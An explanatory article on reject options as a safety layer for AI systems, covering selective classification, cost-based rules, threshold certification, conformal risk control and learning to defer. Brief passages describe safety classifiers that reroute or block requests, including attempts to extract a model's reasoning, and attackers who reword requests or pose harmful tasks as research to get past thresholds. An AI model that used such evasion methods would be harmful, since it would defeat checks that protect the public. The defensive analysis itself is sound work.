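# The reject option as a safety layer for AI systems

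## What is a reject option, and how can it serve as a safety layer?

A reject option lets an AI system withhold its own answer on some inputs, so that the user gets a refusal, another model takes over, or a human makes the decision. Without one, the system produces an output for every input, including those it is very likely to get wrong. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were designing machines to read cheques. AI companies now use it to control how their most capable language models handle risky requests.

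*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) explains the safety case with two self-driving systems. The first always detects pedestrians in daytime but often fails at night. The second performs better overall, but its failures are random, so the driver never knows when to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge the first system safer because people can plan around its failures, for instance by requiring a human to drive after dark.

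Suppose each system meets ten pedestrians, six by day and four at night. The night-blind system misses three of the four at night and nobody by day, so it is right 70% of the time. The erratic system misses two of the ten, so it is right 80% of the time. If a rule then hands control to a human after dark, the night-blind system handles only the six daytime pedestrians and misses none. The erratic system handles the same six and still misses one in five on average, because its failures are random. For the same reason, any other rule based on road conditions would do no better.

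Some vehicle safety systems in use on real roads fail in the dark. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2022) compared vehicles with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Vehicles with the system had 27% lower pedestrian crash rates overall, but there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. A driver who knew only the average would have no reason to suspect this.

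The argument for the night-blind system also depends on a working handover, in which something detects that conditions are bad and a human is ready to take over. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into this step in Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, and it has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. In reduced visibility, the software allegedly fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. The case covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

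### Coverage and selective risk

The predictor is the model that produces the answers, and the rejector is the component that accepts or rejects each input. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the pair as one function that returns either the predictor's output or a special symbol meaning "rejected".

Coverage and selective risk describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. In the driving example, both systems have 60% coverage under the after-dark rule, but the night-blind system has a selective risk of zero, while the erratic one has an expected selective risk of 20%.

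El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the formal version. Let $f$ be the predictor and let $g(x)$ be 1 when the system accepts input $x$ and 0 when it rejects it. Coverage is the average of $g$ over the inputs the system will meet, $\Phi = E[g(X)]$. Selective risk is

$$R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\Phi},$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer and the loss $\ell$ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying by $g$ drops the rejected inputs from the count of errors, and dividing by $\Phi$ turns what remains into an average over accepted inputs.

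A rejector usually gives each question a score, and the system rejects every question that scores below a threshold. For example, a rejector might predict that a language model's chances of answering ten questions correctly are 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.80, 0.72, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20. Without the rejector, the model would get three wrong, the ones with scores of 0.84, 0.55 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers lost |
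|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 1 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 1 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 3 |

Removing the last error means rejecting three more questions, two of which the model would have answered correctly. This is the trade-off between risk and coverage. A system that rejects everything trivially has zero risk, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note, but it is useless. Predictability alone is also a poor goal. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so they score a model and its failure predictor together.

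Selective risk also excludes the rejected inputs. At a threshold of 0.85, the model makes no mistakes on the questions it answers, but it rejects six out of ten, which then need an answer from somewhere else. Whether the whole system is safer depends on what happens to those rejected questions.

### Two reasons to reject

Hendrickx and colleagues divide rejections by their cause. Ambiguity rejection applies when the predictor cannot determine the right answer even though the input resembles its training data, and more data of the same kind would not help. Sometimes the input lacks the necessary information. A smudged digit may be a 3 or an 8, and a shape half hidden by a parked van at dusk may or may not be a person. In other cases the predictor is too simple for the task, such as a model that can only separate classes with a straight line when the true boundary is curved.

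Novelty rejection applies when an input is unlike anything in the training data, so the predictor has to extrapolate. A self-driving car trained in a city without snow faces this in its first blizzard. Hendrickx and colleagues list several sources of novelty: gaps in the training set, broken sensors, gradual change in the world, and inputs deliberately built to mislead the model.

Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection need different evidence, so a safety layer that relies on only one kind can miss failures the other would catch. An input is ambiguous when the possible answers are close in probability, and novel when few training examples lie near it. An ordinary classifier learns the boundary between classes but not which inputs were common in training, so it can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. It can give high confidence to a very strange input that lies far from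 the boundary. A detector that measures only the density of the training data will accept an input that resembles that data, even when the possible answers are equally likely.

### From cheque readers to language models

C. K. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) is about machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. The machine converted each character into an electrical signal and compared it with the signal expected from every possible character. With perfect printing and noiseless equipment, the right character always gives the strongest match. With worn print or electrical noise it may not, so Chow's design included a "rejection channel". One simple rule Chow describes is to reject a character whenever the second-best match is too close to the best. The design also let the designer treat some mistakes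 as more serious than others. Reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because the wrong digit would go unnoticed.

In a second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow studied the tradeoff between errors and rejections under the optimal rule, which rejects a character when the probability of its likeliest identity falls below a threshold. Rejected characters were rescanned or inspected manually. Chow observed that preventing one error usually takes more than one rejection, because the machine also rejects some characters it would have read correctly. Each additional rejection prevents fewer errors as the error rate falls, much as in the ten questions above.

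Chow's optimal rule requires knowing the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a system can guarantee when it has only a finite set of training examples. They studied a strategy that keeps every candidate rule that fits all the examples and answers only where those rules all agree. If the number of candidates is finite and the true rule is among them, this strategy never errs, and the share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee can fail. Even for linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight line or flat surface, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any learner that guarantees no errors must reject every input. The data in this case has no noise and a perfect rule is available, so we should not expect a reject option, in general, to let a language model answer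 a useful share of inputs without error.

Research on current systems uses much the same vocabulary. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) treats a language model that withholds doubtful answers as a case of selective prediction, which means answering only a chosen subset of inputs to keep errors on that subset low. *READY or Not* (2026) does the same for a company's AI agent that either completes a case or passes it to a human reviewer.

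### Where a rejected input goes, and when the check runs

When a system rejects an input, it does not use its own answer, and the designer must choose what happens instead. The system can refuse, giving no substantive answer. It can also reroute the input to another model, called the fallback model, or escalate it to a human for a decision or review. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds a fourth option, collecting more data. Chow's rescan was an early example of this.

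Anthropic uses both refusal and rerouting on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, as its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Automated safety checks called classifiers run on every request and on everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request outright. If a user asks for help generating a software exploit, the system may rerun the request on the older Opus 4.8 and label the response with the model that produced it. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, so the rerun can also end in a refusal.

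Escalation is more common where a professional is already responsible for the outcome. *RADE* (2026) recommends that an offline clinical assistant abstain aggressively and escalate to a clinician. The same paper calls the router in a deployed system "also a safety policy", because it determines how much competence, evidence and oversight each request receives. Engineers usually add routing to save money, but a router tuned only for cost still makes those safety decisions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a measure close to escalation, in which the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity.

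The check can run before, during or after the model generates an answer. A check before generation has access to the input and perhaps to the model's internal response to it. Hendrickx and colleagues call a rejector that works independently of the model "separated" and describe it as a filter in front of the model. Such a filter avoids computing answers that nobody will use, and engineers can add it to an existing model. Its disadvantage is that it has to predict the model's mistakes without observing the model at work. Pacchiardi and colleagues nonetheless require this of the failure predictors in their benchmark, which means that a persuasive wrong answer cannot mislead those predictors.

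A check during generation can stop an answer partway, when the user may already have read the beginning. Anthropic's safeguards do this and also block requests before any output. A check after generation has the most information, since it can use the complete answer and any confidence score the model attaches to it. Hendrickx and colleagues call a rejector that uses the predictor's output "dependent". When an agent acts through software tools, a check after generation can still stop an action that has not run, and *RADE* recommends verification at that point for agents whose actions are hard to undo.

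Hendrickx and colleagues also describe an "integrated" rejector, where rejection is one of the possible outputs of a single model. A language model safety-trained to decline certain requests works similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues present external failure prediction as an addition to such training and to filters on finished answers. They warn that people may mistake increased safety for absolute safety and rely too much on the combination.

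### Predicted error and predicted misuse

The examples so far have used "failure" for both wrong answers, such as a misread cheque or a mistaken dose, and competent answers that do harm, such as working instructions for a weapon. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists cases of both. In one, a data science team wants to use language models to reformat data only when it predicts that the output will be correct. In another, a provider rejects prompts that it predicts will lead the model to produce content that violates the provider's safety policies. Both are reject options with a score and a threshold, but the scores estimate different things. From here on, "predicted error" means an estimate that the answer will be wrong, and "predicted misuse" means an estimate that a competent answer would help someone do harm.

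Anthropic's treatment of biology questions shows why one estimate cannot replace the other. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic reroutes virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5 because it is less capable in biology and so less useful to a malicious user. A predictor of error would instead accept many of these requests, because it would give them a high chance of success, and the sensible fallback for any it rejected would be a stronger model.

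Predictions of harm are also harder to check than predictions of error. An evaluator with an answer key can score a model's answers as right or wrong and train a failure predictor on the results. But harm depends on who is asking and why, and the text of a request may not reveal either. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to prevent. People with bad intentions exploit this overlap between legitimate and dangerous work by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research, whereas most inputs that cause errors are not designed to get past a safeguard.

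A false positive is an acceptable input that the safety layer rejects. If the layer is predicting error, that means a question the model would have answered correctly, whereas if it is predicting misuse, it means a harmless question that someone had a legitimate reason to ask. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted many false positives of the second kind because it judged that a single misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, and deliberately triggers on some requests that are very likely benign as a safety margin.

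## When should a system answer, refuse, reroute or ask a human?

Anthropic sets its safety margin in biology by weighing the consequences of blocking a harmless question against those of helping with a dangerous one. Every reject option involves such a comparison, even if its designer never writes down the numbers. A system should reject an input when answering would, on average, have worse consequences than the alternative.

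### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. For an input $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability of the likeliest answer. If the system answers at all, it should give that answer, which is wrong with probability $1 - p(x)$. The expected cost of answering is therefore $1 - p(x)$, while rejecting costs $c$ for certain. Rejecting is cheaper when

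$$1 - p(x) > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p(x) < 1 - c.$$

Chow's rule chooses the option with the lower expected loss for each input. This also minimizes the total expected loss, because the decision on one input does not change the loss on any other.

If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure, and if the penalty is a hundredth as large, only when it is at least 99% sure. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so rejecting never lowers the expected penalty once $c$, the rejection penalty divided by the error penalty, reaches 0.5.

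The rule assumes that the system knows $p(x)$, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that knowing these probabilities exactly is impossible in practice. The system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when $c$ is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

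Even so, modern neural networks can put an input on the wrong side of the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that class probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep networks. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence on a group of inputs but gets only 70% of them right. With a rejection cost $c$ of 0.2, the system answers them all at an average cost of 0.3 each, although rejecting them would have cost only 0.2 each.

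### Choosing between several destinations

Chow's rule has one price for every rejection. A system that can refuse, reroute or escalate has several, and the fallback model and the human make mistakes of their own. Let $L$ be the cost of an error. If destination $j$ has a fixed cost $k_j$ and errs on input $x$ with probability $e_j(x)$, then sending the input there has an expected cost of

$$k_j + L \, e_j(x).$$

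The system should pick the option, including its own answer, with the lowest sum of weighted error and fixed penalty. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treat handing over to an expert as one more action with its own loss. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the expert's loss as a weighted error plus a fixed penalty for using the expert.

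Suppose a second model costs 1 per request and errs 2% of the time, while a human costs 10 and errs 0.5% of the time. A refusal costs 50 because the user leaves without help, but it carries no risk of a wrong answer. The system's own answer has no fixed cost.

| Cost of an error | Second model | Human | Refusal | Cheapest alternative | Answer if own chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
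| 100 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 | 50 | second model | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1 + 40 = 41 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 50 | human | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 + 200 = 201 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 50 | refusal | 0.5% |

When an error costs 100, the system's own answer has an expected cost of 100 times its chance of error. Rerouting to the second model has an expected cost of 3, so the system should answer when its chance of error is below 3% and reroute otherwise. When an error costs 2,000, the second model's 2% error rate makes it more expensive than the human, who is the cheapest alternative at 20. The system should then answer only when its chance of error is below 1%, and otherwise escalate to the human. The human becomes cheaper than the second model once an error costs more than 600, and refusal becomes cheaper than the human above 8,000.

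In this example, the system's own chance of error determines whether to reject an input, and the cost of an error determines where a rejected input goes. This is true only because the other error rates are the same for every input. In practice they vary, and inputs that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If the second model errs on more than 9.5% of the requests that reach it, the human becomes the cheaper choice even when an error costs only 100. The prices are invented, but a designer can replace them with measured ones, such as the cost of a human review in content moderation.

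The same calculation works for predicted misuse if we replace the chance of error with the chance that an answer helps someone do harm. A less capable fallback model then has a low expected loss. When $L$ is very large, the system answers only if the chance of harm is close to zero, as in Anthropic's original biology safeguards for Fable 5.

Often nobody can specify $L$. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask, for example, how a designer should quantify the harm of disengaging a car's autopilot relative to the harm of letting it make a mistake. They prefer to start from a tolerable error rate, which requires a different method.

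### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows a system's selective risk at every level of coverage. To draw one, an evaluator runs the predictor on labelled test cases and sorts them by the rejector's score, highest first. The evaluator then accepts the top case, the top two, the top three and so on, each time plotting the error rate among the accepted cases.

The table of ten questions in the previous section gives four points on such a curve. Between those points the line is jagged. Selective risk jumps from zero to 20% when the system accepts the fifth question, its first error, and then falls to 14% as it accepts two more correct answers.

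A designer can use the curve to choose a threshold that meets a limit on either selective risk or coverage. If selective risk must stay under 15%, the highest coverage that meets the limit is 70%, and the threshold is the lowest score accepted there, 0.72. If reviewers can handle only 20% of questions, coverage must be at least 80%, which lowers the threshold to 0.55 and raises selective risk to 25%.

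*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) observes that the curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Halving every score would leave it unchanged. Chow's rule, however, compares the score with a fixed number, so the score must be a true probability, at least near the threshold.

A crude confidence score can work well if it ranks cases correctly. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is called the softmax response. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes it as the most popular score of its kind. It is often a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but it can still rank cases well. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark in which the system names the object in a photograph, and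 found about 10% error when the system answered 60% of cases. At the same coverage, the error was more than 20% with a method that needs more computation, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies.

With a perfect ranking, the ten-question system would reach 70% coverage with no errors, because the model gets seven questions right. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* traces the gap between the real curve and this ideal one to five sources: noise in the data, a model too limited for the task, errors in the ranking, the randomness of a finite sample, and a remainder. Simple recalibration adjusts the scores so that answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. But it mostly leaves the order unchanged, so fixing a bad ranking requires a better score.

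Curves also allow fair comparisons between systems. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. A fair test compares the two at the same coverage. This is difficult with some systems, because a rejector trained together with its predictor may need complete retraining for each new rejection rate, as Hendrickx and colleagues note.

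### Certifying a threshold on held-out data

At the threshold of 0.72, the model got one of seven questions wrong. That 14% error rate is not a reliable estimate of future errors, because the sample is tiny. It is also too optimistic, because the designer chose the threshold for its low error rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a score's ability to rank errors does not guarantee a particular error rate among the answers it selects.

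Geifman and El-Yaniv published an algorithm in 2017 that provides such a certificate. It starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate $r^*$, and a set of $m$ labelled examples that played no part in training. The designer also picks $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the certificate is wrong. The procedure is a binary search:

1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence.
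2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold, and accept every example that scores at least as high.
3. Count the errors among the accepted examples.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that is consistent with this count.
5. If the bound is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold so as to accept more. Otherwise, try a higher one.
6. Repeat about $\log_2 m$ times, halving the range each time, and return the last threshold with its bound.

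The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in a set of independent trials. If $n$ accepted examples contain $e$ errors, the bound is the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true rate were $b$. At any higher rate, so few errors would be even less likely. For instance, 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases give an observed rate of 1% and a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%.

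Each threshold the algorithm tries adds another bound that could fail by chance. The algorithm therefore divides $\delta$, the total allowed probability of failure, by the number of trials and uses the result in every bound. With 25,000 examples there are 15 trials, so a $\delta$ of 0.001 leaves less than 0.0001 for each. This keeps the chance that any of the 15 bounds fails to at most 0.001.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, setting the threshold on about 25,000 images and checking it on another 25,000. When an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses was right, the ResNet-50 network met a 2% error target, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, while answering 59% of the test images. Its actual error rate on those images was 1.9%. With one guess per image, it could answer only 26% at the same target. The study's two networks are long outdated, but recent work on language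 models follows the same pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also computes an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and keeps the most permissive threshold that meets the target.

The certificate's usefulness depends on the confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that if the score ranks cases very badly, the resulting bound can be far from the target. The algorithm's output would then show that it could not reach 2%, and the designer would need a better score or a better model.

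#### How many cases does a strong claim need?

For rare and serious errors, the main obstacle is the amount of data. The best possible test result is no errors at all, and in that case the binomial equation shrinks to

$$(1-b)^n = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln (1-b)}.$$

For a claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, $\delta = 0.05$ and $b = 0.0001$. This gives $n \approx 29{,}956$, or about 30,000 accepted cases with no errors. A claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 error-free cases, and a claim of 1 in 100 needs about 300.

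These figures are for one threshold fixed in advance. One error among the accepted cases raises the number needed for the 1-in-10,000 claim from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the designer tries 16 thresholds and splits $\delta$ between them, the claim needs nearly 58,000 accepted cases even with no errors. Rejected cases do not count towards these totals, so a system with 60% coverage needs about 50,000 labelled inputs to collect 30,000 accepted ones.

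Someone also has to label all these cases correctly. A reviewer who errs 0.5% of the time, like the human in the cost example, would mislabel about 150 of 30,000 cases, fifty times the number of errors expected from a system that fails once in 10,000 cases. For most uses of language models, a designer can therefore certify error rates of around 1% with moderate effort, but certifying that failures are very rare takes far more data and much cleaner labels.

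### Conformal risk control

A second family of methods gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts from a loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For example, the loss can be 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or rejects. Raising the threshold never adds wrong answers, so it cannot increase this loss.

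The method measures the loss on $n$ labelled cases, known as the calibration set, and picks the least cautious setting $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Here $\hat{R}_n$ is the average loss on the calibration set, $B$ is the largest possible loss on one case, and $\alpha$ is the target. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary case with loss $B$ to the data. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the total loss including the imaginary error can be at most 10, so the system may have given at most 9 wrong answers.

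The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case will be at most $\alpha$. This expectation is an average over both the next case and the random draw of the calibration set, so a particular calibration set can produce a threshold whose expected loss exceeds $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with software that marks growths in images of the gut. They set a target of missing at most 10% of the pixels that show growths and ran the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.9%, but the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so many runs exceeded 10%.

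The difference matters most for rare errors. With a target of 1 in 10,000, the formula allows a threshold after 9,999 calibration cases without a wrong answer, a third of the number in the previous calculation. But a system with twice the permitted error rate would still pass this test about 13.5% of the time. The guarantee holds on average because other calibration samples contain an error and lead to a more cautious threshold. A company that calibrates a system once and deploys it widely has only one sample, so the high-probability certificate suits serious errors better.

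#### Errors among the answers given

The loss in this example counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs. If the system answers 40% of inputs and gives wrong answers on 1% of all inputs, then 2.5% of its answers are wrong. Users usually care about the second figure, the selective risk, which can rise as the threshold rises. In the ten-question example, raising the threshold from 0.72 to 0.84 rejects two correct answers and no wrong ones, so the selective risk rises from 14% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses that can rise in this way, the original method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount.

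*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proposes a fix based on how much the result changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. If the change is small, the original procedure is nearly right, and a designer can correct the remaining error by setting a slightly stricter target. The threshold tends to be stable when the score ranks cases well. When the ranking is poor, the error rate can stay close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, so adding or removing a single case can change the chosen threshold a lot.

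Angelopoulos tested the repair on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy on accepted images. The estimated correction was only 0.006, but it raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. A rival method with a high-probability guarantee was much more conservative, so it left more images unanswered than the target required. The correction is estimated from resampled data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof of its reliability to future work.

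#### The assumption that the future resembles the past

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and the future case are exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this to mean that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering of the cases. This means the next case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. The 2017 algorithm makes the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution.

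*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real settings may violate exchangeability and that the guarantees can fail under distribution shift. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets past the threshold violates the assumption on purpose. For predicted misuse, a certificate based on past traffic therefore provides little assurance against determined attackers, however large the sample.

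### Learning to defer

So far, the decision to reject a case has depended only on how well the model is likely to handle it. When rejected cases go to a human, the decision should also depend on how well the human is likely to handle them, since human performance varies from case to case too.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is unreliable on melanomas that lack pigment, so an ordinary rejector passes them on. But if the doctor is even worse at these cases, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor knows another illness very well, the model should pass on those cases even when it is fairly confident.

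The table puts invented numbers on this example, with both kinds of case equally common.

| Kind of case | Model correct | Doctor correct | Fixed threshold of 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | doctor | model |
| Illness the doctor knows well | 85% | 97% | model | doctor |

The fixed threshold sends both kinds of case to the wrong decision-maker and gets 72.5% of cases right overall. Sending each case to whoever is better at it raises this to 83.5%. No fixed threshold can match that, because any threshold that sends the second kind of case to the doctor also sends the first.

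Madras and colleagues use the term "learning to defer" for training a rejector on this comparison. Their training objective counts the model's loss when the model answers and the human's loss when the human does, whereas ordinary rejection learning adds a constant penalty for every rejection. They prove that the two objectives are equivalent when the human has the same loss on every case, so using a constant penalty amounts to assuming that the human is no better at some cases than at others.

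Mozannar and Sontag derive the best possible rule when the model's errors and the human's errors cost the same and the human's time is free. The system should defer when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{human correct} \mid x).$$

This is Chow's rule with the human's chance of error on that input in place of the constant $c$.

To train such a system, they add one output to the classifier, which stands for "defer". Each training example needs the input $x$, the correct label $y$ and the human's decision $m$. If $q$ denotes the network's softmax outputs, the loss on one example is

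$$-\log q_y(x) \; - \; \mathbb{1}[m = y] \, \log q_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term of the loss pushes the network towards the correct label. The second applies only when the human was right, and it pushes the network towards deferring. When the human was wrong, only the first term applies, so the network is trained only to predict the correct label. A designer can also reduce the weight of the first term on examples the human gets right, so that the classifier's training focuses on the examples the human gets wrong.

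A simpler method is to train one model on the task and a second to predict whether the human will be right, then compare their confidence levels. With enough data and flexible enough models, this also reaches the best rule, but the classifier never learns to specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups in which the human is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on both groups fits neither well, whereas one trained alongside the rejector can ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat comparing confidence levels by 6.4 percentage points on average.

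The advantage is smaller on real images and depends on the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who recognised some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. Learning to defer beat the confidence method by about 1 percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, it led by almost 8 points (70.1% against 62.3%).

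In another test they simulated an average human annotator from real crowdworkers' labels. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. With the confidence method, the annotator and model together were right 95.1% of the time, so adding the model did not improve accuracy. Learning to defer reached 96.3% but sent 48% of the images to the human, against about 21% for the confidence method. Its training objective did not include the cost of human time, so a company paying for each review might well prefer the confidence method despite its lower accuracy. The fixed charge in the rule for several destinations would correct this, and Mozannar and Sontag note that their framework can include one.

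Neither method guarantees fair treatment. Mozannar and Sontag also tested systems that label tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated human equally accurate on both groups. When the confidence method combined the two, the gap grew to 45 points. Learning to defer did not reduce it significantly. A designer therefore has to measure the whole system, since the combination can be less fair than either component.

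Most of this evidence comes from simulated humans. Madras and colleagues also used partly synthetic data, because records of real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. Real reviewers get tired and change jobs, and they may behave differently once a machine selects their cases. A rejector trained on last year's decisions may therefore not suit this year's team. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, reasoning that human errors follow common patterns. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites newer methods that handle several experts, learn from data missing many expert decisions, and control each expert's workload.

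### Is it worth training the model and the rejector together?

Joint training can also help when no human is involved. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) explains why with an exam in which students must answer any five of ten questions, each on a different topic. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who spreads the same effort over all ten. Similarly, a network that will answer only 70% of its inputs might do better if it concentrates on those during training.

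SelectiveNet is a single network with one output for the answer and another for the decision to accept. The designer sets a target coverage $c$ before training. The training loss is the error on accepted examples plus a penalty proportional to $\max(0, c - \text{coverage})^2$, which stops the network from rejecting every difficult example. A third output, used only during training, learns to answer every example. Without it, the network would focus on an easy subset before learning useful features, and overfit to that subset.

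On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its softmax response. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. The gains are consistent but small in absolute terms, about two fewer errors per thousand answers at 80% coverage.

A threshold set on training data can miss its coverage target. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the ordinary network's threshold on its training images and aimed for 75% coverage, it answered only 64% of new images, probably because networks tend to be more confident on images they have already seen. SelectiveNet, with the same target, answered 80%. Setting the threshold on fresh data fixes this, and the data need no labels because coverage is just the share of inputs the system answers. With 5,000 fresh images, coverage should be within about 2 percentage points of the target,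 with 95% confidence.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that SelectiveNet performs better when it selects cases by softmax response than when it uses its purpose-built accept output. This suggests that joint training helped SelectiveNet mainly by improving its answers, and less by improving its choice of which cases to answer. But the evidence is mixed, since on ImageNet the paper's own jointly trained selector beat older methods that relied on softmax response.

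*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* finds a similar pattern in language models. It compares an external threshold with TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 59.5% for an external threshold on a simple probability score at the same coverage, and 84.6% for a threshold on a stronger score based on whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because training had improved its answers.

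The paper therefore recommends training the model purely for accuracy and adding an external threshold afterwards. This gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and won 17 of 27 comparisons. An operator can also move the threshold at once if the penalty for an error rises from 100 to 2,000, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely moved even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining. This makes the external threshold the sensible default for a system whose only alternative to answering is to refuse. Learning to defer still has an advantage when cases go to a human, because the model's confidence contains no information about which cases the human is good at.

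## Can an outside predictor tell that a model will fail before it answers?

A threshold works on a score, and most of the scores in the previous section came from the answering model itself. An assessor is a separate model, trained on past test results. Before the answering model produces any output, the assessor estimates the chance that it will succeed on a given input.

People find it hard to predict whether a model will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a study by Nicholas Carlini in which human forecasts of GPT-4's performance were only slightly better than guesses. Trained assessors can do much better on inputs like those they learned from. They do worse on unfamiliar inputs, and even good ones miss many errors.

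### How to build an assessor

The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Run the answering model on a large set of test questions with known answers.
2. Record whether it succeeded or failed on each one.
3. Describe each question by a set of features, such as its length or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
4. Train a small classifier to predict success from these features.
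5. Compute the same features for each new input, and reject it if the predicted chance of success is below the threshold.

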